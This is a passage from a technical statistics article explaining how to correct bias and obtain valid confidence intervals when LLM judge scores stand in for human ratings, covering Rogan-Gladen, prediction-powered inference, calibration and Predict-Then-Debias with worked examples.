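Dividing by J is part of the problem, because it multiplies every sampling error by 1/0.6, or 1.67. Suppose the judge accepts 28 of the 80 bad answers instead of 24, which is about one standard deviation more than expected. The estimated specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.65, and the estimate of θ falls from 0.60 to 0.56. The formula also wastes information because it uses the ratings only to estimate the judge's error rates, although the share of good answers among those rated, 120 of 200, is also an estimate of θ.

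To calculate the confidence interval, Lee and colleagues add one success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate, and about two successes and two failures to the judge's verdicts on the unrated answers. They also shift the interval's centre slightly. The company's interval would run from 0.50 to 0.69. They simulated the same error rates with 200 ratings and 1,000 test outputs, at 21 true rates from 0 to 1. At each one, the interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time.

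With unlimited judge verdicts and a random labelled sample, the variance of the Rogan-Gladen estimate, relative to that of the human ratings alone, simplifies to

(1 − ρ²)/ρ²,

where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and ratings. Rogan-Gladen therefore beats the human ratings only if ρ² is above 1/2. When half the outputs are good, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 85% on both. The company's judge has a ρ² of 0.39.

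Lee and colleagues checked seven judges against this kind of threshold on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. None passed, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini passed on AlpacaEval, where judging was easier.

Lee and colleagues estimated the win rates of six models, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the Chatbot Arena votes as labels. The correction reduced the average bias for all six. The 95% intervals were 0.18 to 0.27 wide and contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of random splits.

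The same idea extends to ratings with more than two levels. The correction then inverts a table that gives the probability of each judge score for each human rating. A scale from 1 to 5 needs 20 probabilities, which is a lot to estimate from 200 ratings. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers on a six-level review scale, with a judge that favoured the middle levels. The correction reduced the number of "weak accepts" from 312 to 265, when the true number was 250. It raised the number of "strong accepts" from 43 to 57, when the true number was 50, so the error stayed at 7.

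### Subtracting the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not need the error rates. It takes the judge's average on the unrated answers and subtracts its average error on the rated ones:

average S (unrated) − average of S − H (rated).

The company's judge accepts 66% of the rated answers and people call 60% of them good, so the judge's average error is 0.06 and the estimate is 0.66 − 0.06 = 0.60. If both sets come from the same population, the expected value is E[S] − E[S − H] = E[H], however bad the judge is. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, write PPI as the average prediction plus the average residual H − S, and note that this has the same structure as a correction statisticians developed for missing data in the 1990s.

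The variance of PPI is

Var(S)/n + Var(S − H)/m,

which gives the company a standard error of 0.032. There is no division by J, so four more wrongly accepted answers in the labelled sample would lower the estimate only to 0.58.

PPI can still be less precise than the human ratings alone. Comparing the two variances shows that PPI wins only if

Cov(H,S)/Var(S) > (1 + m/n)/2.

The left side is the slope from the Berkson test, which for this judge is 0.818 − 0.176 = 0.64. The threshold is 0.55, so PPI helps a little. With a slope of 0.4, PPI would do harm by adding more noise from the judge than it removed.

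### Giving the judge less weight

PPI++ avoids this by weighting the judge. It starts from the average human rating and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's averages on the two sets:

average H (rated) + λ × [average S (unrated) − average S (rated)].

A weight of λ = 0 gives the human ratings alone and λ = 1 gives PPI. If by chance the rated answers are better than the unrated ones, the judge will probably accept more of them, and the second term lowers the estimate. The weight that minimises the variance is

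λ = slope of H on S/(1 + m/n),

or 0.64/1.1 = 0.58 for the company. The standard error is then 0.028. With the best weight, PPI++ is never less precise in large samples than the human ratings alone, since a useless judge gets a weight of zero.

Reducing the standard error from 0.035 to 0.028 is equivalent to having 308 ratings instead of 200, and Arawjo's formula for effective ratings gives the same number. For the company's earlier ratings from 1 to 5, the standard error is 0.076 with human ratings alone, 0.071 with PPI and 0.061 with PPI++.

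### The efficient estimator and Berkson error

All these estimators except Rogan-Gladen have the same form. They replace H with some function f of the judge score, average it over the unrated answers, and add the average residual from the rated ones:

average f(S) + average of H − f(S) (rated).

For any fixed f, the estimate's expected value is E[f(S)] + E[H] − E[f(S)] = E[H], so a bad choice of f makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. PPI uses the judge's score unchanged, f(S) = S, and PPI++ uses f(S) = λS.

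Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the best choice is f(S) = E[H|S], the calibrated score. The resulting estimator averages the calibrated score over all the answers, rated and unrated. They call it the efficient estimator because, in large samples, no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance without further assumptions. In the worked example, averaging the converted verdicts from earlier (0.818 for an accepted answer and 0.176 for a rejected one) gives 0.60.

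This is where Berkson error reappears, since the calibrated score has a Berkson remainder U. The variance of the efficient estimator follows the earlier split of Var(H) into an explained and an unexplained part:

Var(E[H|S])/(n + m) + Var(U)/m = 0.092/2,200 + 0.148/200.

The explained part can be estimated from the judge's scores on all 2,200 answers, but the rest can be estimated only from the 200 human ratings. This second term makes up 95% of the total variance, so collecting more judge scores would hardly help. The standard error is 0.028, the same as for PPI++. The two methods always agree in large samples for a yes/no judge, because the judge has only two possible scores and a straight-line correction can match the calibrated score exactly at both.

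| Estimator | Value used in place of H | Standard error | Estimate if the judge accepts four more bad labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | None | 0.035 | 0.600 |
| Rogan-Gladen | None (uses q1 and q0) | 0.047 | 0.564 |
| PPI | S | 0.032 | 0.580 |
| PPI++ | 0.58 × S | 0.028 | 0.589 |
| Efficient | E[H\|S] | 0.028 | 0.589 |

The residual term corrects the estimate when the calibration is wrong. Suppose the company reuses last year's calibrated values of 0.90 for an accepted answer and 0.25 for a rejected one. Across the answers, these values average 0.68, which is too high. The residuals of the 200 newly rated answers average −0.08, and adding this brings the estimate back to 0.60. The standard error stays at about 0.028. An imputation method that relies on the Berkson model alone lacks this correction because it assumes that the remainder averages zero.

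If the company instead calibrates by taking the average rating at each score in the same 200 answers, the residuals average exactly zero and the term has no effect. The term matters again if the calibration comes from older data or from a flexible model that smooths over the scores. A flexible model also tends to fit its own labels too closely, which makes the residuals on those labels smaller than they would be on new answers. Song and colleagues call using the same labels for both calibration and correction "double-dipping" and show that it produces intervals that are too narrow. Splitting the labels between the two steps, as in the Berkson test, prevents this.

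The interval also has to allow for uncertainty in the calibration. Landesberg and Narayan tested this with GPT-5's ratings in place of human ones. Intervals that treated the calibration as known contained the true average in 15% to 52% of runs. When they refitted the calibration in every bootstrap sample and added the labelled residuals, coverage rose to between 93% and 99%.

When a judge can give more than two different scores, the efficient estimator can be more precise than PPI++. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge that sorted items into classes 1, 2 and 3, with average human ratings of 1, 2 and a third value that they raised from 3 to 9. At 3, the raw scores are already calibrated, and all the corrected estimators were equally precise. As the third value rose, every corrected method kept valid intervals, but PPI became the least precise, PPI++ was somewhat better, and separate averages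 for each class were the most precise. At 9, the residual variance is 9 for PPI, 3 for the best straight line and 1 for separate averages. With unlimited judge scores, 200 human ratings would therefore give the same precision with separate averages as 600 with a straight line.

### Theory, simulations and win rates

Chen and colleagues prove how the estimators rank by variance when the judge gives yes/no verdicts and the labelled sample is random. The efficient estimator, PPI++ and maximum likelihood share the smallest variance, PPI has the next smallest, and Rogan-Gladen has the largest unless the judge is perfect. Maximum likelihood chooses the values of θ, q1 and q0 that make all the observed verdicts and ratings most probable.

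The maximum likelihood estimate has exactly the same variance as the best weighted average of the Rogan-Gladen estimate and the estimate from the human ratings alone. In the worked example, that average gives 65% of the weight to the human ratings and 35% to Rogan-Gladen, which shows how much information Rogan-Gladen leaves out.

Their simulations used 2,000 outputs, of which people had labelled 1%, 5% or 10%, and judges with a sensitivity and specificity between 0.6 and 0.8. All the corrected methods produced 90% intervals with roughly the right coverage, though Rogan-Gladen's were often too wide. Rogan-Gladen's estimates were also noticeably biased with only 20 labels. The intervals from PPI++ and the efficient estimator were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI's. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan-Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++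 and the efficient estimator.

The advantage over PPI depends on the setting. It is only 11% in the worked example. With unlimited judge scores and a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8, the advantage is about 11% when half the outputs are good and about 35% when a tenth are good.

Chen and colleagues then estimated the win rate of Claude Opus 4 against three other models on Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each pair of models had between 414 and 494 human votes, and each of 1,000 random splits used 10% of these as labels. The naive 90% intervals never contained the true win rate in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, but they nearly always did in one where the judge's errors canceled out. PPI++, the efficient estimator and maximum likelihood came close to 90% coverage in all six, with intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide. PPI's intervals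 were 0.35 to 0.44 wide, and Rogan-Gladen's were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, so they gave almost no information about the win rate.

These judges were weak, with a Youden's J between 0.14 and 0.46. An ordinary 90% interval from the 41 to 49 labelled votes alone would be about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so the judges seem to have added no precision, even with the best corrections. The study is good evidence that PPI++ and the efficient estimator avoid the naive estimate's bias, but it gives no reason to prefer them to a plain average of the votes when the judge is this poor.

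### How many ratings a judge can save

With unlimited judge scores, PPI++ multiplies the value of each human rating by

1/(1 − ρ²).

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased correction can achieve more than this for yes/no scores. They also show that the factor cannot exceed 2 when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

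When a model rarely makes mistakes, a judge that makes as many of its own can't isolate them, which helps explain the bound. Suppose a model is right on 90% of questions and the judge gives the wrong verdict on 10% of its answers. The judge is most useful if all its mistakes are wrongful rejections. It then rejects 20% of the answers, half of which are right. In this best case ρ² is 0.44, so a human rating combined with the judge's verdicts is worth at most 1.8 human ratings alone. If half the judge's mistakes were wrongful rejections and half were wrongful acceptances, ρ² would be about 0.2 and the factor about 1.25.

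The bound matters most for new models that may be better than any available judge. It still applies to a stronger judge if the models being evaluated are equally strong. The bound also rules out any gain from Rogan-Gladen in these cases, since that estimator needs a ρ² above 1/2 to beat the human ratings. In the company's case, the judge is right about 82% of the answers and only 60% of the answers are good, so the bound doesn't apply, but the factor is still only 1.63.

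In experiments on MT-Bench and MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Dorner and colleagues found savings of more than a factor of two only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. They proved a slightly weaker version of the bound for judges that return a continuous score.

They also show why a high agreement rate is a poor measure of bias. A judge that agrees with people on 90% of outputs can misstate the share of good ones by up to 10 points if its mistakes all go in one direction, and by less if some of them cancel out. If a judge marks models against its own answers, a better model can even get a lower score, because the judge marks the model wrong when the model is right and the judge is not. When Llama 3 70B, which is right on 79% of MMLU questions, supplied the answer key for ten leading models, their ranking changed substantially.

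### When the labels come from another population

Everything so far assumes that the rated and unrated answers come from the same population. Often they don't. The company might have 200 ratings of last year's assistant and want to evaluate this year's. Suppose people called 80% of last year's answers good, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on them, and it now accepts 66% of the new answers. The estimators no longer agree, because each one assumes that something different has stayed the same. (The table shows results for large samples.)

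| Estimator | What must be the same in both populations | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | P(H), the share of good answers | 0.80 |
| Calibration alone | P(H\|S), the share of good answers after each verdict | 0.733 |
| PPI | The average of H − S | 0.68 |
| Rogan-Gladen | P(S\|H), the judge's sensitivity and specificity | 0.60 |

Last year, the share of good answers was 0.923 among accepted answers and 0.364 among rejected ones. Calibration weights these shares by this year's proportions of accepted and rejected answers, which gives 0.66 × 0.923 + 0.34 × 0.364 = 0.733. The efficient estimator gives the same figure. Its residual term can't correct the estimate because it is computed from last year's answers, where the calibration is correct. With unlimited judge scores, PPI++ also gives 0.733.

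If the judge's error rates have carried over, the true share is 0.60 and the Rogan-Gladen estimate is correct. The other estimates are too close to last year's 0.80. PPI moves 60% of the way from 0.80 to 0.60, a fraction equal to J. Calibration moves 34% of the way, a fraction equal to ρ² for last year's answers. With a weak judge, a calibrated estimate therefore stays close to the share in the old labels.

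If P(H|S) is the same in both sets, the true share is 0.733, and Rogan-Gladen is too low by 0.13. This would happen if the sets differed only because somebody selected answers by their verdicts. For example, the company might have taken all the answers from the same assistant but sent its raters a larger share of accepted answers than the 66% in the full set. Good answers that the judge rejected would then be too rare among the labels, so the judge's sensitivity would appear to be 0.90 instead of 0.83. Its specificity would appear to be 0.70 instead of 0.81. This kind of selection doesn't affect calibration on the verdict.

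Lee and colleagues argue that the Rogan-Gladen assumption is the natural one for automated judges. An evaluator usually runs the same judge with the same prompt on the labelled and test sets, so its error rates on good and bad outputs should be stable. The share of good outputs may differ between the sets, because people often collect labels in advance to study the judge's mistakes, while the test outputs arrive later and in batches of varying quality. In their simulation, half the test outputs were good, and the share among the labelled ones ranged from 25% to 75%. Rogan-Gladen was unbiased across this range, whereas PPI and calibration were biased whenever the shares differed.

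They also state that calibration requires the share of good outputs to be the same in both sets. That follows only if the judge's error rates are the same in both. If the sets differ because outputs were selected by verdict, the share of good outputs differs too, but calibration still works.

Landesberg and Narayan tested the claim and largely conceded it. They varied the share of wins among the labelled comparisons from 30% to 70% while keeping it at about 51% in the test set. Rogan-Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.007. The calibrated estimate's bias ranged from −0.14 to +0.14, so calibration corrected only about a quarter to a third of the mismatch. They reply that evaluators can usually draw labels from the population they are testing. When the two shares matched, the typical error was 0.009 for calibration and 0.032 for Rogan-Gladen, which had to convert the judge's continuous score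 to a yes or no.

A more serious objection is that the judge's error rates may also change, because the same judge is now rating different outputs. A better assistant probably makes subtler mistakes, and a judge that caught 70% of the old ones may catch only 60% of the new ones. If 60% of the answers are good, the judge would then accept 70% of them all, and Rogan-Gladen with the old error rates would estimate the share of good answers as (0.70 − 0.30)/0.6 = 0.67. The judge accepts 4 points more than the old error rates predict, and the correction magnifies this to an error of nearly 7 points.

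Fiedler makes this objection to Lee and colleagues, shows that any mismatch in the error rates is multiplied by 1/J, and finds such mismatches between two models answering the same biology questions. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) finds the same mechanism when one version of an AI agent replaces another.

Covariates can make either assumption easier to believe. If the judge is more lenient towards long answers and the new assistant writes longer ones, the overall error rates will change even if the rates at each length stay the same. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for short and long answers, correcting each group, and combining the results. Calibration can adjust for covariates in the same way by using E[H|S,Z]. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a single correction carried over from other data can fail when error rates vary with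 covariates, and that the data may support only a range of values for kinds of output with no labels.

If the company caused the difference itself because it used known probabilities to choose which answers to label, it needs neither assumption. Weighting the labelled residuals by those probabilities, as described earlier, makes the efficient estimator unbiased again.

Otherwise the company can't tell from the old labels and the new verdicts which assumption is right, because both assumptions are compatible with the judge accepting 66% of the new answers. It can find out by collecting new ratings and repeating Landesberg and Narayan's check of whether the remaining error averages zero. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 ratings for each new population. If the true share is 0.60, a check with 50 ratings would detect the error in the calibrated estimate of 0.733 about two times in three,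 and a check with 100 would detect it more than nine times in ten.

When the check fails, adding the average residual from the new ratings to the calibrated average corrects the estimate. This is the same efficient estimator, but with residuals from the right population. Landesberg and Narayan prefer to recalibrate or to report no absolute figure, because this correction fixes only the average and leaves the calibration wrong for individual scores.

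### Putting bounds on the judge's errors

If the company can't collect new ratings and doesn't fully trust either assumption, it can still report a range. Suppose it is confident that the judge's sensitivity on the new answers is between 0.85 and 0.95 and its specificity is between 0.6 and 0.8. With p = 0.66, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a lowest share of good answers of 0.47, when sensitivity is 0.95 and specificity is 0.6, and a highest share of 0.71, when sensitivity is 0.85 and specificity is 0.8. This range includes values below one half, even before allowing for sampling error, so the company couldn't claim that most of its answers are good.

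*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) builds bounds like these into the estimation. Its method, constrained maximum likelihood, finds the θ, q1 and q0 that best fit all the verdicts and ratings while keeping the judge's error rates inside set intervals. If the judge accepts more of the unrated outputs than the labelled sample would suggest, ordinary maximum likelihood accounts for some of the difference by adjusting the error rates. The bounds limit that adjustment, so the rest of the difference has to come from a higher θ.

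By default, Shen and colleagues compute the intervals from the ratings. They start with a uniform prior for each error rate, update it with the ratings, and take the middle 75% of the resulting distribution. For the company's 200 ratings, this would restrict sensitivity to between about 0.86 and 0.92 and specificity to between about 0.64 and 0.75. The intervals are wider when there are fewer ratings.

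Their theory covers the simpler case in which the evaluator fixes both error rates at single values. If these values are correct, the variance is

[θ(1 − θ)/m]/(1 + ρ²n/m).

That would reduce the company's standard error from 0.028 to 0.016. If the assumed sensitivity or specificity is wrong, the estimate has a bias that more data can't remove. In the company's example, the formulas imply that an error of about 3 points in the sensitivity or 4 points in the specificity would cancel the gain. Few evaluators know a judge's sensitivity and specificity that precisely, which is a reason to use intervals instead.

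The gains in the experiments were modest. On a set of toxic comments and a set of answers with safety labels, the mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with PPI++ or the efficient estimator, which is roughly what 10% more ratings would achieve. A version that grouped outputs by the judge's confidence and set bounds for each group reduced the error by up to about 30%, mostly when labels were scarce. The theory does not cover intervals that come from the same labels as the estimate, although using the same labels for both worked well in the experiments.

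In Shen and colleagues' set-up, the rated and unrated outputs come from the same model, so the bounds account for a shortage of labels but not for a change of population. To use the method on this year's assistant with last year's ratings, the company would need a separate θ for each year, or last year's 80% would pull the new estimate upwards. It would also need wider bounds based on how much the judge's error rates had varied across earlier audits, because last year's ratings alone can't show how far those rates have moved since.

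## Correcting a regression that uses judge scores as a covariate

The company may also want to know whether better answers bring users back. Suppose it takes the first answer that each of 2,000 users received and records whether the user returned within a month (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0). Half of them did. It would like to run the regression

Y = α + βH + γZ + ε,

where Z stands for topic and length. It has Y, Z and the judge score S for every user, but raters have scored only a random 200 of the answers.

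Say the scores and ratings vary as in the company's first labelled sample, and each extra rating point raises the chance of a return by 10 percentage points (β = 0.10). A regression on the 200 rated answers alone would estimate β with a standard error of 0.032. A regression on the raw judge scores of all 2,000 would have a standard error of only 0.010, but its slope would centre on 0.063, because the average rating rises by only 0.63 for each extra point of S. (These standard errors leave out topic and length, and a straight-line model for a yes/no outcome keeps the arithmetic simple.)

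### Regression calibration

Regression calibration replaces each judge score with its calibrated score and then runs the regression as usual.

1. In the rated answers, regress H on S and Z.
2. Use that equation to calculate the calibrated score E[H|S,Z] for all 2,000 answers.
3. Regress Y on the calibrated score and Z.

The calibrated score has Berkson error, so H equals the calibrated score plus a remainder U that averages zero at every combination of S and Z. Substituting this into the regression gives

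Y = α + β × E[H|S,Z] + γZ + (βU + ε).

If the error is nondifferential, the part in brackets is unrelated to the calibrated score and to Z, so the regression estimates both β and γ correctly. With a straight-line calibration, the estimate of β equals the slope of Y on S divided by the slope of H on S, with Z in both regressions. For the company, this is 0.063/0.63 = 0.10.

The division also shows why the standard error has to include the calibration step. If b is the slope of H on S, then approximately

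SE(β)² = [SE(slope of Y on S)² + β² × SE(b)²]/b².

Regression software that treats the calibrated scores as known leaves out the second term. The omission is minor here, since the standard error is 0.016 without the term and 0.018 with it. But b is estimated from only 200 ratings and is uncertain by about 9% of its value, and adding users doesn't reduce that uncertainty. With 200,000 users and the same 200 ratings, the software would report a standard error of 0.0016 when the correct figure is about 0.009. Economists call a covariate that comes from an earlier estimate a "generated regressor", and Arslan notes that its standard errors need this adjustment when the calibration sample is small. Bootstrapping all three steps together makes this adjustment.

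### Why every covariate belongs in the calibration

Suppose half the answers are long, people rate long answers 0.6 points lower than short ones with the same judge score, and the judge gives long answers 0.4 points more on average. Length has no effect of its own on whether users return. If the company calibrates on S alone and then adds length to the final regression, it gets a slope of 0.108 for helpfulness and −0.06 for length. The length slope is negative because the calibrated scores are too high for long answers, but the company would conclude that long answers make users less likely to return. Adding length to the calibration gives the correct slopes of 0.10 for helpfulness and 0 for length.

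The same thing happens when several covariates have error. Arslan simulated an outcome that depends on two true scores, with slopes of 0.6 and 0.4. The true scores had a correlation of 0.5, and the analyst saw only a noisy measure of each, with a reliability of one half. Over 1,000 datasets of 2,000 observations, the results were:

| Calibration | Average slopes (true values 0.6 and 0.4) | 95% intervals containing the true slope |
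|---|---|---|
| Each score from its own measure | 0.668 and 0.533 | 19.9% and 0% |
| Each score from both measures | 0.601 and 0.400 | 95.1% and 95.1% |

Separate calibration multiplies each measure by 0.5, which gives the best prediction from that measure alone. The other measure also carries information, because the two true scores tend to be high together. The best prediction of the first score from both measures is 0.467 times its own measure plus 0.133 times the other. When the calibration ignores the second measure, the remainder U for the first score is still related to that measure, which raises the second covariate's slope in the final regression. The first covariate's slope rises for the same reason, so both slopes are too high.

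If the judge scores helpfulness and factual accuracy separately, the company should calibrate each rating on both scores, as well as on topic and length.

The calibration must not include the outcome Y, however, because the predicted ratings would then contain some of the outcome they are meant to explain. In the company's example, using E[H|S,Y] as the calibrated score would give a slope of 0.24 instead of 0.10.

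### When users like what the judge likes

Regression calibration fails if the judge score is related to Y for some reason other than H and Z. Suppose half the answers have a warm tone. The judge scores them 0.8 points higher than other answers with the same human rating. Human raters ignore tone, but users who get a warm answer are 15 percentage points more likely to return. Tone is unrelated to helpfulness, so a regression on human ratings would still give 0.10.

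Half the answers have the tone feature, so its variance is 0.25, and it adds 0.8 × 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.03 to the covariance between S and Y. Regression calibration divides that covariance by the covariance between S and H, which is 0.76, so its estimate rises by 0.03/0.76, from 0.10 to 0.14. The estimate for helpfulness therefore includes part of the effect of tone. This bias of 0.04 is larger than the standard error of an estimate from the human ratings alone, so the company would do better to ignore the judge.

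If the company suspects that tone is causing the bias, it can remove the bias by measuring tone and adding it to Z in both regressions. It can't do this for a feature it hasn't thought of, and the outcome test would probably not reveal one. With 200 rated answers, that test would detect this tone effect less than one time in five.

Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* that statisticians designed regression calibration mainly for studies without their own labelled sample. Some analysts use the method even when they have such a sample, but it still depends critically on the assumption that the error is nondifferential. If the labelled sample includes Y, analysts can correct the regression without that assumption.

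### Multiple imputation

Multiple imputation is one way to use that information. The company fits a model for H given S, Z and Y in the rated answers, then draws a random rating from it for each unrated answer. It runs the regression on the completed data, repeats the whole procedure perhaps 50 times, and averages the slopes. The standard error combines the usual sampling error with the variation between repetitions.

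Here Y does belong in the imputation model. Without it, the imputed ratings would have no relation to Y beyond what S and Z explain, and the slope among the imputed ratings would be only 0.10 × 0.47/1.17 = 0.04. Including Y also lets the model account for any direct link between S and Y, so multiple imputation does not require nondifferential error.

Multiple imputation needs a correct model for the distribution of the missing ratings. Kluger and colleagues object that its intervals are not guaranteed to contain the true value as often as they should. They cite experiments with satellite data by Proctor, Carleton and Sum (2023), in which nominal 95% intervals in some cases contained the true value less than 80% of the time. Ratings from 1 to 5 that pile up near the top of the scale would be hard to model well. Multiple imputation is still convenient when several variables have gaps and several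 analysts need the same completed data, but it is risky for estimating a single slope from judge scores.

### Predict-Then-Debias

Predict-Then-Debias needs no model of the ratings or of the judge's error. The company fits its regression three times: with human ratings on the rated answers, with judge scores on the same rated answers, and with judge scores on the unrated answers. The estimate is

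judge slope (unrated) + [human slope (rated) − judge slope (rated)].

In the warm-tone example, both judge slopes approach 0.087 in large samples and the human slope approaches 0.10. The estimate therefore approaches 0.087 + (0.10 − 0.087) = 0.10.

The argument works for any kind of judge error, whether classical, Berkson, differential or none of these. Because the rated answers are a random sample, the two judge slopes approach the same value, g, so the estimate approaches g + (β − g) = β, whatever g is. The regression model doesn't have to be right, because β is the slope the company would get if people rated every answer. But the rated and unrated answers do have to come from the same population.

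Like PPI for averages, the basic version can add more noise than it removes, so Kluger and colleagues recommend a tuned version:

human slope (rated) + ω × [judge slope (unrated) − judge slope (rated)].

The difference in brackets averages zero in large samples, so the weight ω affects only the estimate's precision. The best weight is the covariance between the two rated slopes divided by the sum of the variances of the two judge slopes. For the company, this is about 0.57.

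Suppose by chance the human slope and the judge slope on the rated answers are both 0.12, while the judge slope on the unrated answers is 0.087. The basic version gives 0.087 + 0.12 − 0.12 = 0.087, which overcorrects. The tuned version gives 0.12 + 0.57 × (0.087 − 0.12) = 0.101. Without a tone effect, the standard error is 0.030 for the basic version and 0.026 for the tuned one, versus 0.032 for the human ratings alone.

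Each coefficient can have its own weight, or the correction to one coefficient can draw on the judge-based estimates of all the others as well. With ten topics, the company's regression has 12 coefficients, so the simpler scheme needs 12 weights and the fuller one needs 144. Kluger and colleagues recommend one weight per coefficient as the default. In their experiments, the fuller scheme gave slightly narrower intervals, but those intervals contained the true value somewhat less often.

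The software that fits the regression can also produce a confidence interval, by bootstrap:

1. Draw 2,000 users with replacement from the full dataset, keeping track of which ones have a human rating.
2. Fit the three regressions on the redrawn data and store the coefficients.
3. Repeat these two steps about 2,000 times.
4. Calculate the weight for each coefficient from the variances and covariances of the stored values.
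5. Combine the three coefficients from each redraw using that weight, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the 95% interval.

Kluger and colleagues prove that these intervals are valid in large samples, however bad the predictions are. If refitting the regression 2,000 times on a large unrated set is too slow, a faster version fits it once and draws the judge slope from a normal distribution with the standard error that the software reports.

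If the company oversamples some answers for rating, both the rated and unrated answers need weights. For example, if it rates a quarter of the answers with uncertain judge scores, each unrated answer in that group gets a weight of 1/(1 − 1/4), or 1.33, because the unrated set contains too few of them.

### Tests with predicted covariates

Most tests of prediction-powered methods replace the outcome with a prediction, but Kluger and colleagues focused on covariates. In one example, they regressed house prices on income, night-time light and road density, using map squares about one kilometre wide. House prices and income were available for every square. Outside a small complete sample, they used estimates of night-time light and road density from daytime satellite images.

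Each of 10,000 simulations drew 40,000 squares, of which 1,500 had complete measurements. The regression on satellite estimates consistently overstated the coefficient for night-time light. Using only the 1,500 complete squares gave an unbiased estimate, but it varied so much that it was sometimes further from the truth than the satellite-based one. Predict-Then-Debias gave an approximately unbiased estimate that varied less than the one from the complete squares alone.

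They then ran seven experiments with linear, logistic and quantile regressions on data about proteins, house prices, tree cover and incomes. The 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time or slightly more. The naive estimates were often badly biased, and not always towards zero. The basic version sometimes gave far wider intervals than using the complete sample alone, so tuning matters in practice.

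These experiments had between 500 and 1,000 complete observations, and the company has 200. The percentile bootstrap gave intervals that were too narrow in Arawjo's small samples, so the company shouldn't assume the large-sample guarantee holds at that size.

### Correcting the parts of a slope

Economists have developed a closely related correction for language-model labels. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, correct the numerator and the denominator of the slope separately. If all variables are differences from their averages, the slope of Y on H is the average of HY divided by the average of H². Their estimate is

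[average SY (unrated) − average (S − H)Y (rated)] / [average S² (unrated) − average (S² − H²) (rated)].

This amounts to using PPI twice, once for each average.

They tested it on the 10,000 congressional bills described earlier, which trained annotators had also sorted by policy topic. For bills about government operations, the uncorrected estimate of the sponsors' average position on a liberal-to-conservative scale varied with the model and prompt, ranging from −0.064 to −0.024 across the middle 90% of combinations. The average for all bills was −0.062, so these sponsors looked typical under some combinations and more conservative than average under others.

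Ludwig and colleagues then simulated datasets of 5,000 bills with 250 human labels, using topic as the covariate. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the value from human labels when GPT-5-nano assigned the topics.

| Labels | Median regression | Regression at the 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 90.0% | 40.5% |
| Corrected | 93.4% | 90.8% |

With GPT-3.5-Turbo's labels and only 125 human ones, the corrected figures fell to 90.9% and 86.8%. So in small samples the correction still removes most of the problem, but its intervals are a little too narrow. It was more accurate than using the human labels alone in many of the regressions, but not all.

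This kind of correction also gives researchers less reason to search for a convenient prompt, because every prompt leads to an estimate of the same slope. *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) describes a replication of annotation tasks from 21 published studies in which a handful of reworded prompts could make virtually any hypothesis look statistically significant. Ludwig and colleagues suggest also using the labelled sample to choose the prompt, though the correction then needs separate labels.

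### Why PPI++ can fail with a predicted covariate

PPI++ extends to regression by correcting the loss, the quantity a regression minimises, such as the average squared error. It adds the loss computed from judge scores on the unrated answers and subtracts the loss computed from judge scores on the rated ones. The corrected loss must curve upwards in every direction so that it has a single lowest point.

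For squared error, the curvature depends on the average square of the covariate. When a judge replaces only the outcome, the covariates are the same with human and judge labels, so the subtraction can't make the curvature negative. When a judge replaces the covariate and gets full weight, the curvature is

average H² (rated) + average S² (unrated) − average S² (rated),

which can be negative. Suppose the covariate is whether an answer contains a fabrication. Raters find one in 1% of the rated answers, while the judge flags 6% of the rated answers and 4% of the unrated ones. The curvature is 0.01 + 0.04 − 0.06 = −0.01, so the loss keeps falling as the slope grows and has no minimum. A smaller weight on the judge makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

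Kluger and colleagues warn that PPI++ loses its guarantee of valid intervals in such cases. The correction by Ludwig and colleagues divides by the same expression, so it can also become unstable when labels are scarce. Predict-Then-Debias avoids the problem because each of its three fits is an ordinary regression, but no method would estimate this slope well with only two fabrications among 200 rated answers. Kluger and colleagues give examples where PPI++ has the smaller variance and others where Predict-Then-Debias does.

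### Roots in the theory of missing data

Chen and Chen proposed the estimator behind Predict-Then-Debias in 2000, for studies that take a cheap measurement of everyone and an expensive one of a subsample. According to Kluger and colleagues, it is equivalent in large samples to a special case of a class of estimators that Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao published in 1994 for regressions with partly missing covariates. These estimators weight each complete observation by one over its chance of selection, and add a term that uses the predictions to reduce the noise.

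Gronsbell, Gao and colleagues (2026) show in *Another look at statistical inference with machine learning-imputed data* that PPI also belongs to this family, but its added term is usually not the best one, so PPI can do worse than the labelled data alone. They prove that Chen and Chen's estimator never does worse than the labelled data alone in large samples. Their results concern predicted outcomes, but Kluger and colleagues prove the same for predicted covariates.

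Carlson and Dell (2025), in *A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data*, apply this theory to AI predictions in economics. They treat the human label as missing data, so the estimate's validity depends on how the researcher chose which items to label, not on the model's errors. Better predictions only make the estimate more precise.

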